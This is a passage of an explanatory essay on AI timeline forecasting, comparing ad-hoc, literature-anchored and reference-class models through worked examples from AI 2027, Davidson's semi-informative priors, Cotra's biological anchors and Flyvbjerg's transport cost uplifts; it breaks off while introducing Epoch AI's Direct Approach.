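# Ad-hoc models and reference-class models in AI scenario forecasts: how author bias gets in and how to check for it

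## What separates an ad-hoc model from one anchored in past cases or published work

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed account of one possible future, offered as at least partly predictive. AI forecasts of this kind describe which abilities AI systems will gain and when, how companies and governments will respond, and what the outcome will be. They usually rest on a quantitative model, and how far to trust their dates depends a good deal on how the authors built it. Some authors build an ad-hoc model from their own judgement. Others start from the record of similar past events, or take their equations and numbers from published research.

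A well-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to two alternative endings, one in which the race to build more powerful AI continues and one in which it slows down. They wrote the story period by period, threw the draft away and wrote it again, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal is "predictive accuracy".

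Scenario planning tests a strategy against several plausible futures without assuming that any one of them will happen, according to Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group. The economist Anton Korinek, for instance, set out three: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. A scenario can also be a proposal. *AI 2040: Plan A* was published in July 2026 by the AI 2027 team, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a proposal, not a prediction, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. Wrong dates would be a minor flaw in either kind of scenario, but in a scenario forecast the dates are the main thing a reader can check.

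### From assumptions to dates

The model underneath a scenario forecast turns assumptions into dates and probabilities. A simplified case shows how. Suppose that AI systems can now complete tasks that take a skilled person *h* hours, that some milestone requires tasks of *H* hours, and that the manageable task length doubles every *D* months. The wait for the milestone is then

*t* = *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

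If tasks are one hour long today and the milestone is 160 hours (about a month of work), reaching it takes 7.3 doublings. That is 51 months if the length doubles every seven months and 29 months if it doubles every four, so changing one number moves the milestone by almost two years. An author who thinks the doublings will speed up has to replace the formula as well, which moves the date again. Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, modellers usually give each one a range, draw values at random many thousands of times and collect the results as a spread of possible dates.

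A story can use only one date from that spread. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027, their single most likely year, and later added a note that their medians, the dates by which they thought the milestone as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. The medians are later because the milestone cannot arrive before today but might take decades, which gives the spread a long tail on the late side. In *Timelines Forecast*, which presents the model accompanying the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave overall medians of 2030 and 2028 respectively for the first AI system to outdo the best human engineers at coding. A reader who took the story's date as the forecasters' central estimate would have thought they expected the milestone sooner than they did.

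### The inside view and the outside view

Assumptions like these can come from the details of the case or from the record of similar cases. Psychologists worked out the difference in the 1970s, partly from an embarrassing project of their own. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman recalls assembling a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, when the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

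He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, about other teams that had started from scratch. Fox said that about 40 per cent of them had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated his own team a little below average. Minutes earlier, Fox had written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's, because it had not occurred to him to use what he knew about other teams to forecast his own. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm and nobody ever used the textbook.

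Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke." He claims only that a forecaster who uses the method with a well-chosen set of comparisons will at least learn roughly where the answer lies, and may find that the existing estimates are far from it.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) draws the general distinction between singular information, which concerns the case at hand, and distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky called forecasting from singular information the internal approach and forecasting from distributional information the external approach. These are now known as the inside view and the outside view.

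Kahneman and Tversky also explained why the inside view tends to produce schedules that are too short. A building goes up on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disruption is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent things each have a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. People who go through the plan step by step rarely appreciate how much these small risks add up, and the margin they add for delay is too small. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy, and noted that it often occurs even when underestimates are penalised. They wrote that looking at the distribution of outcomes in similar cases doesn't guarantee accuracy, but gives some protection against completely unrealistic predictions.

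In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo traced over-optimistic forecasts to an inside view that "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". A scenario writer takes this inside view, building each stage of the forecast on the one before.

### Three kinds of model

An ad-hoc model is a forecasting model that its authors make for one occasion, and whose structure or key parameters come mainly from their own judgement. In a literature-anchored model, a reader can trace the structure and parameters to published models, measurements or datasets made for other purposes. A reference-class model starts with a set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to the present one (the reference class). It takes its starting probability from how often the outcome occurred among those cases (the base rate), such as Fox's 40 per cent.

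A literature-anchored model can cite a hundred papers and contain no base rate, but it is easily confused with a reference-class model because both seem to draw on more than the author's opinions. The Direct Approach, from the research group Epoch AI, is one example. It uses published scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, to derive an upper limit on the computing power that a transformative AI would need, and then projects when developers will be able to afford that much. It includes no data on how often comparable technologies have arrived on schedule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, classes most AI forecasting methods as inside-view because they rely on technical parameters or extend observed trends.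 Citing many papers therefore doesn't protect a forecast from the planning fallacy. Fox cited none and drew his reference class from memory, yet his forecast was the best in the room.

Ad-hoc and literature-anchored models differ in degree. Kahneman and Tversky observed that intuition enters even a mathematical forecast, through the modeller's choice of variables, their weights and their starting values. This suggests examining a model's structure (its quantities and the form of the equations that connect them) separately from its parameters (the numbers that go in), since a modeller can borrow either one and invent the other.

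The group behind AI 2027 used both approaches. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Plotted against the date on a suitable scale, the results fall near a straight line, and AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says that such a line "is a great place for a forecast to start". The group had to judge for itself how long a time horizon the milestone requires and whether the line will bend before then.

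Six models from the field spread out along both axes as follows.

| Model | Source of the structure | Source of the key parameters | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors (Tom Davidson, 2021) | Laplace's law of succession, a standard rule of probability | History of attempts at transformative technologies; the author's decision on what counts as an attempt | Reference-class |
| METR's time-horizon trend (2025) | Exponential curve through test results | Measured doubling time, about seven months from 2019 to 2025 | Literature-anchored |
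| Direct Approach (Epoch AI, 2023) | Published scaling laws | Projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency | Literature-anchored |
| Biological anchors (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) | The author's own comparison of the computing power AI needs with what developers can buy | Estimates of computation in brains and evolution; assumptions about spending and algorithms | Mixed |
| Takeoff model (Tom Davidson, 2023) | Earlier compute-based modelling plus a feedback loop from AI to AI research | Hardware and efficiency trends; a highly uncertain rate at which AI replaces researchers | Mixed |
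| AI 2027 timelines forecast (2025) | METR's trend and a benchmark curve, with the authors' own sequence of further steps | METR's data for the start; the authors' estimates for most of what follows | Ad-hoc |

Every model here involves judgement, and someone else might move a row up or down a place. Davidson's semi-informative priors are the only row with a reference class, but even their central estimates range from mid-century to as early as the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues, depending largely on what he counts as a trial and how fast he assumes research inputs are growing. Other models would fill in the gaps, such as Epoch AI's GATE, which joins a forecast of AI capabilities to a macroeconomic model of automation.

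Biological anchors shows that a citation constrains a forecast less than it seems to. Estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what the researcher measures and how, so a modeller can cite a respectable source for any value in that range. The forecast still depends on the modeller's reason for choosing one value over another, and Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the predicted date by decades.

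### What "published" means in this field

In AI forecasting, being anchored in published work is weaker evidence of a model's quality than it is in many sciences. Sarma and colleagues find most of the field's literature outside indexed academic journals, in research organisations' blogs, online forums, prediction-market platforms and independently published reports. Cotra posted biological anchors as a draft on the forum LessWrong, and Kokotajlo and colleagues put AI 2027 on its own website. There are exceptions, such as the survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, but that is a survey of opinions, not a model. Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model have shaped expectations in industry and government. Sarma and colleagues write that neither has had systematic independent replication or adversarial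 testing, although biological anchors did attract some thoughtful public criticism.

The researchers' picture of the field is an informed impression rather than a count. They say they did not do a systematic review, and language models wrote most of the prose, which the researchers then revised and checked against the original sources. Still, the places where the main models appeared support that impression.

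"Published" here means that others can read the work, whether or not it has been peer reviewed. Anchoring a model in such work is still useful, because whoever measured a number for some other purpose had no reason to bend it toward the forecaster's conclusion. But the field is small, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors. Davidson's takeoff model extends Cotra's approach, so a third modeller who cites both may be relying on one person's estimate twice. Anyone checking a parameter should trace it back to the original measurement or guess.

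### When there is nothing to anchor to

"Ad-hoc" describes where a model came from, not how good it is. Kahneman and Tversky themselves accepted that many prediction problems are essentially unique, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. In such cases, they wrote, the expert can only work from the details of the case. Some questions about AI are harder still. Convergence Analysis points out that nobody can work out how often humanity comes safely through the arrival of transformative AI, since there are no past arrivals to count. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, except that theirs was even further removed from past case studies.

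Lifland and Jurkovic's page has included a similar admission since December 2025. It says their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they think is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from conclusively. That seems right, though a forecaster with so little evidence could also decline to forecast or give a date without a model. An ad-hoc model at least lets other people find and change the guesses. It also lets the authors revise their views in public. The group released a rebuilt model, also in December 2025, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project added further methods for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

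Forecasters are too quick to claim that their case is unique. Kahneman and Lovallo found that decision-makers have a strong tendency to treat their problems as one of a kind, and Kahneman and Tversky thought that detailed knowledge of a case and intense involvement in it make the tendency worse. People who have written the same scenario twice have a lot of both, so they may be especially prone to it.

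Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to change the quantity being predicted. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but fairly easy to compare by the percentage they went over budget. This approach partly works for AI, because although AGI has never arrived, people have been forecasting it for a long time. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of these forecasts by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who could not tell the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier ones that had already failed. They also cite Jacob Steinhardt's comparison of forecasts with results on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Those forecasts erred in the opposite direction, with AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at prediction) both expecting too little progress. A forecaster's date will therefore move later if the reference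 class is old predictions of human-level AI, and earlier if it is the recent benchmark forecasts.

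## Computing a starting probability from a reference class

Seymour Fox produced his forecast in a few minutes, from memory, because a colleague asked him to. Bent Flyvbjerg, then at Aalborg University in Denmark, turned the same move into a procedure that a government could write into its rules. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, gives three steps, and his advice on exceptions supplies a fourth:

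1. Choose a class of past projects similar to the one at hand, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Collect the outcomes of the projects in the class and lay them out as a distribution.
3. Place the present project in that distribution and read off the likely result.
4. Move away from that result only for a stated reason, backed by evidence that this project differs from the others.

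At no point does the forecaster try to imagine what will happen to the project.

Flyvbjerg's data came from transport projects. Adjusted for inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 per cent more, and roads 20.4 per cent more. New railways carried about half the passengers their planners predicted. He blames optimism and, where cities compete for public money, deliberate understatement of costs. He argues that errors caused by poor data or crude models would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved, but the cost forecasts got no better in 70 years.

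In 2004 the UK's Department for Transport adopted "uplifts" based on these records. An uplift is a percentage that a project's promoters must add to their estimated cost, and it depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept.

| Type of project | Projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
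| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

The first recorded use came that October, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters put the base cost at £255 million and added £64 million, or 25 per cent, for contingencies and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. It applied the rail uplifts to the same base cost and calculated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for a 50 per cent chance of staying within it, or £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. The department's rules allowed a smaller uplift if the promoters could show strong evidence of better risk control, but Arup thought their case for one was weak.

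The rule seems to have worked. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a study of 107 major projects, found that the average overrun fell from 38 per cent to 5 per cent after Britain introduced reference class forecasting. Bigger budgets are easier to keep to, so the fall is evidence that forecasts improved, not that building became cheaper. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out the effects of other changes made in the same years. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that use of the method is spreading while questions remain about its validity and limits. Flyvbjerg concedes that a class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies and that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and both limits apply to AI.

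### Counting years of failure

There are no completed AGI projects to count, so Davidson (2021) uses the record of failure instead. His study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Once a year this person learns how much research and computing power have gone into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the years ahead.

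Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster begins with a belief about that chance and lowers their estimate after every failure. The standard tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before the trials begin.

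With 64 failed years up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and 91 per cent within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. The answer also depends on the length of each trial, since monthly trials raise that 91 per cent to 99. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence. After *n* years without the event, its version gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) over the next *m* years. After 70 years without AGI, that is still 12.5 per cent over the next decade, because the rule considers no reason for doubt other than past failure.

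Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster be sceptical from the start. His generalised rule has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance of success at the first trial, before any failures.
- The number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that initial belief. A higher number means that failures change it more slowly.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
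- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt.

After *n* failures, the chance of success at the next trial is

1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the special case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1. Davidson chose *v* by asking which updates looked sensible. If *f* is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success, a *v* of 0.1 lowers the annual chance to 1/600. He finds that change much too large, since 50 failures are not very surprising at those odds. A *v* of 10 lowers the chance only to 1/105. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, which reduces the formula to 1/(1/*f* + *n*). An *f* of 1/300 is then equivalent to having seen one success in 300 imaginary trials, and 70 real failures lower the annual chance to 1/370.

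For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failing at each trial. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials comes to

*m*/(1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1).

By the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed since 1956 without AGI in Davidson's sense. With one virtual success, the rule then gives these figures:

| First-trial probability | Median wait, as seen from 1956 | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
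|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure have little effect on a forecast that was sceptical to begin with. If *f* is 1/300, they lower the annual chance of AGI only from 0.33 to 0.27 per cent. Davidson concludes that the failure so far can't justify a very low probability of AGI in the near future. Anyone who gets such a low probability from this model must have assumed from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of *f*.

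### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson uses four reference classes to estimate *f*. For each, he looks at how often comparable efforts succeeded within some period and finds the *f* that would produce the same success rate. If a quarter of such efforts succeed within 100 years, *f* is about 1/300. If half succeed within 50 years, *f* is about 1/50.

| Reference class | Basis for the estimate | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
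|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | How many of about ten such technologies could plausibly arrive in a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
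| Developments that transformed work and society | Two past cases | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Data on how long they took to resolve | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Of Davidson's four reference classes, mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he trusts them least because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The class of transformative developments has two members, and he allows that perhaps neither had an impact comparable to AGI's. His list of ambitious technologies contains only successes, so he has to use judgement to adjust for the missing failures. By contrast, Flyvbjerg had data on 172 roads, including the budget and final cost of each.

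Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak". He combined them without a formula and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He adds that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

A commenter on Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should also fit other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. This is a good test, because if the method predicts many world-changing inventions every decade, *f* is too high. Davidson included his class of technologies under development in 2020 to guard against this, although he gives little weight to the limit he derived from it.

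### When a trial is not a year

Counting calendar years gives 1960 the same weight as 2020, though far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in total AI research to date, measured in researcher-years. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI will take, and equal percentage steps spread the probability over many orders of magnitude.

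To set *f* for these smaller trials, he assumes that a field growing at a typical rate should get the same forecast as before. He takes the typical rate to be 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11 per cent a year, so AI has roughly two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. This raises his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 per cent.

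The same adjustment works on the figures for 2026. If AI research has grown by 11 per cent a year and continues to do so, the 70 failed years count as about 175, and the next ten years as about 25. With *f* at 1/300, the ten-year chance rises from 2.6 to 5.0 per cent. With *f* at 1/50, it rises only from 7.8 to 10.0 per cent, because faster growth also increases the count of past failures, and these lower the estimate more when *f* is higher.

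Davidson's other alternative is a 1 per cent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. This needs two more guesses. The first is how many doublings of computing power one doubling of research is worth. Davidson estimates about five, based on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The second is how much developers will spend on the largest training run by 2036, for which he tries $100 million and $100 billion. With *f* at 1/300 per calendar year, these amounts give a 7 per cent and a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, respectively.

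These guesses can change the result more than *f* does. An extreme sceptic who sets *f* at 1/3000 and counts calendar years gets a 0.5 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. If the same sceptic counts computing power instead, treats doubling it as equal to doubling research, and expects the higher spending, the chance is 8.1 per cent. That is almost twice what Davidson gets when he counts calendar years with his own *f*, which is ten times higher.

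His final estimate gives each of the three trial definitions a weight of 30 per cent and leaves 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result is an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1 and 18 per cent. He also calculated that the central figure would fall to 4.6 per cent if AGI had not arrived by 2025, so that is now the figure to quote.

### How much of the author remains

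Flyvbjerg writes that in the outside view "Human bias is bypassed". This is a fair description of forecasting a road budget, where the outcome is a recorded sum of money and the reference class has 172 members. It is much less true of forecasting AGI, as Davidson says at length.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a generally favourable review, notes that the framework depends very heavily on the first-trial probability, which rests on "a subjective selection of reference classes". (The review gives Davidson's best guess for this input as 4 per cent, but he used 1/300. The 4 per cent is his result for 2036 using calendar-year trials.) Davidson says he chose the four classes because he could derive usable limits from them, and that they are not necessarily the most relevant. He set the weights on the trial definitions by intuition.

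He also says that he sometimes adjusted the inputs after seeing the probabilities they produced, looking for a balance in which both seemed reasonable. This is a respectable way to reason, but it lets the author's opinion about AGI back into a calculation that was meant to be independent of it. Someone who finds a 20 per cent chance ridiculous will lower *f* until the figure looks sensible. Davidson also chose 2036 as the target year partly to make his answer easier to compare with an earlier estimate. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10 per cent. Davidson knew that figure when he started, but his answer came out slightly below it, so there's no sign that he adjusted it to match.

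Changing the start date alone has a fairly small effect on the estimate. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and in 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. With *f* at 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent, and moving it to 1650 lowers the chance to 2.3 per cent. The date matters more in combination with other choices. For example, if the forecaster counts researcher-years and starts with a high *f*, moving the start to 2000 raises the estimate from 15 to 25 per cent.

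The forecaster also chooses what counts as success. Davidson admits that his judgements would probably not respond to small changes in the definition of AGI. That is awkward because AI researchers' answers depend heavily on the milestone. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

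Other critics reject the framework itself. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* thinks the idea of a clear-cut "first trial" makes no sense, and calls the prior "useless". Another, under *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, objects that technology improves, so the chance of success should rise over time. Davidson tested something close to this second objection with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. When he held the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed, his estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. Assuming a constant chance therefore distorts the estimate somewhat, but less than a poor choice of *f* does. Nobody has to take the "first trial" literally, because an *f* of 1/300 can mean that someone in 1956 should have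 expected a median wait of about 300 years. It is harder to say whether anyone could have had good grounds for that number, and the commenter has a point there.

### Picking the class to suit the conclusion

Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient and extravagant ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply, and the time from the first idea for a technology to a working version, such as from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing for computers. Davidson wasn't sure what values of *f* these would give, but a sceptic would probably pick the first. People who agree on a class can still disagree about *f*. Davidson's own values for the class of ambitious technologies alone range from 1/3000 to 1/50, which gives a 0.5 to 12 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

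Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, thought the method's prestige was making this problem worse. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) urged people to stop using the phrase. He wrote that it had originally meant reference class forecasting, but people now applied it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His lists of things people called the outside view and things they called the inside view both included Cotra's biological anchors model. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. People gave the other uses credibility that only reference class forecasting had earned. For example, someone who adds a few years to a forecast because "things take longer than people expect" is using intuition to decide how many.

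He accepted the use of reference classes but objected to the idea that forecasters have to take the outside view on an AI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI capability) because nobody has ever seen one. He called this exactly backwards, since the method would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to study. He also agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance than an analogy does, and he cited Davidson's four classes as a proper use of the term. By that standard, though, a class with two members is an analogy, and a list of 11 hand-picked successes is not much better.

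One reviewer replied to the post that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" as well, and that it would be enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Another reader kept both "inside view" and "outside view" because they mark a real difference between reasoning from mechanisms and reasoning from patterns, without implying that either is better. Kokotajlo called the milder version of his advice very sensible but stood by the stronger one. The milder version is enough for checking a forecast, as long as the checker asks specifically which cases are in the class and how each one turned out.

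Davidson guards against a convenient choice of class by using several, deriving a limit on *f* from each and weighting them by relevance, so that no single class can decide the answer. The weights are still a matter of judgement, and the historical record does little to correct them. It does count against very optimistic values: if a forecaster gives equal weight to an *f* of 1/10 and an *f* of 1/100, the 64 failures up to 2020 reduce the weight on 1/10 to 17 per cent. But if the forecaster splits the weight equally between 1/100 and 1/1000, the two ends of Davidson's preferred range, the same failures only reduce the weight on 1/100 to 39 per cent.

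A stricter safeguard is to fix the classes before anyone knows which projects they will apply to, as the Department for Transport did. It grouped schemes with statistically similar risks of overrun into categories and published an uplift for each, so the choice of category wasn't left to promoters, who would probably like to make it themselves. For an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget, the uplift is 32 per cent for a guided bus on wheels, which counts as road, and 57 per cent for one on tracks, which counts as rail.

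AI forecasting has no equivalent authority. A forecaster can still write down the reference classes, start date and trial definition before calculating anything, then apply the same choices to other technologies to see whether the results are believable. Davidson suggested such a backtest on the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, but left it for future research.

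## Taking equations and parameters from published AI forecasting work

A forecaster who finds too few cases in every reference class for AGI can take equations and parameters from published models of AI progress. Five sources come up repeatedly: Cotra's biological anchors, Davidson's takeoff model, METR's time horizons, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach and GATE. Each mixes measurements with guesses, and readers can mistake a guess for a measurement once someone else has cited it. Biological anchors is old enough that people have checked its inputs against what happened, so it is the best available test of how well borrowing protects against author bias.

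### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer would be able to afford the training run that produces transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her answer is the first year in which

*C* × *A* ≥ *R*.

Here *C* is the computing power that a developer can buy for one training run, counted in arithmetic operations. *A* is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since 2020, and *R* is the number of operations the run would need with 2020's algorithms. *C* × *A* is called effective compute. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes *n*/log₁₀(*g*) years to grow 10ⁿ-fold.

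Cotra projected *C* from trends in hardware prices and spending. Nobody had measured *R*, so she weighted several guesses based on biology. She put 65 per cent of the weight on a system that runs about as much computation as a human brain, split among three assumptions about how long a period of activity each training example must cover. She gave 5 per cent to the computation a brain performs while growing up, 10 per cent to an estimate from the size of the human genome and 10 per cent to the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. The last 10 per cent covered the chance that none of these would be enough.

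Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

The biological guesses attracted much of the criticism but had little effect on the forecast date. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that the highest and lowest guesses cancel out. Removing all but the most plausible, a brain-sized system with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. Cotra's forecast of spending and hardware prices was close, and the largest error was in *A*.

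Cotra had little evidence to work with. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which Davidson also used to convert research into computing power. They found, based on six image-recognition systems, that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved about every 16 months. The only other systematic study she knew of covered six fields, mostly before modern AI. She didn't examine it in detail and relied on a colleague's summary, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

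She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, reasoning that large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, but nobody could yet do that for transformative AI. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

Her estimate was about 30 per cent a year, a halving time of 32 months. In Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, the rate was 200 per cent a year, a halving time of seven and a half months. Alexander explains that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the savings on it.

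The formula shows how much each part of this error matters. Alexander says reaching AGI would take about a trillionfold (twelve orders of magnitude) increase in effective compute. The waits below assume constant growth, which is simpler than Cotra's own projection.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates | 3.6-fold | 22 |
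| The same, with Hernandez and Brown's rate left unadjusted | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| The same, with Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI's figures throughout | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's adjustment accounts for about four years of the error and the published rate for about five. Better use of the literature would have removed only the four years due to her adjustment, because the true rate was faster than any she could have cited. The fastest figure in her sources was a halving time of 13 months. A forecaster who takes a number from a paper also inherits the paper's mistakes and the cutoff date of its data.

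Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge. He measures the error in Cotra's date against the dates forecasters now favour, because AGI had not arrived when he wrote. The errors in the growth rates are better established, since they are based on data about what developers bought and how efficiently they used it.

Cotra could have allowed for the chance that a source was bad. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that her model was overconfident because she gave variables such as algorithmic efficiency a single value instead of a range. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving by the date of today's median forecast. A range for a borrowed number should therefore reflect the chance that the number measures the wrong thing, as well as the error bars in the original study.

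### Three later models based on computing power

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model keeps Cotra's comparison and adds a feedback loop. As AI systems improve, they take over more of the research, so research effort grows faster than the number of human researchers. Davidson assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces *r* doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and he uses a similar rule for hardware. If *r* is above 1 and AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even on a fixed stock of chips.

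Davidson could estimate *r* from past data on research spending and efficiency, but he had to guess the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His central guess was about 10,000-fold. Without feedback, crossing that gap takes seven years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and four years if it grows 10.7-fold a year. The gap largely determines how fast the takeoff is. The date of the takeoff depends mainly on the computing power that full automation requires, which Davidson estimated using Cotra's anchors.

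According to Alexander, the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson's model assumed algorithmic progress as slow as Cotra's, and when John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures, the date became 2030. Correcting the inherited growth rates moved the date by 13 years, while adding the feedback had moved it by 10. Because both models shared this error, citing both for a date around mid-century would have counted it twice.

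Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, replaces the biological guesses with measurements of language models. Such a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and its loss is a measure of how badly it does so. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*ˣ + *b*/*D*ʸ.

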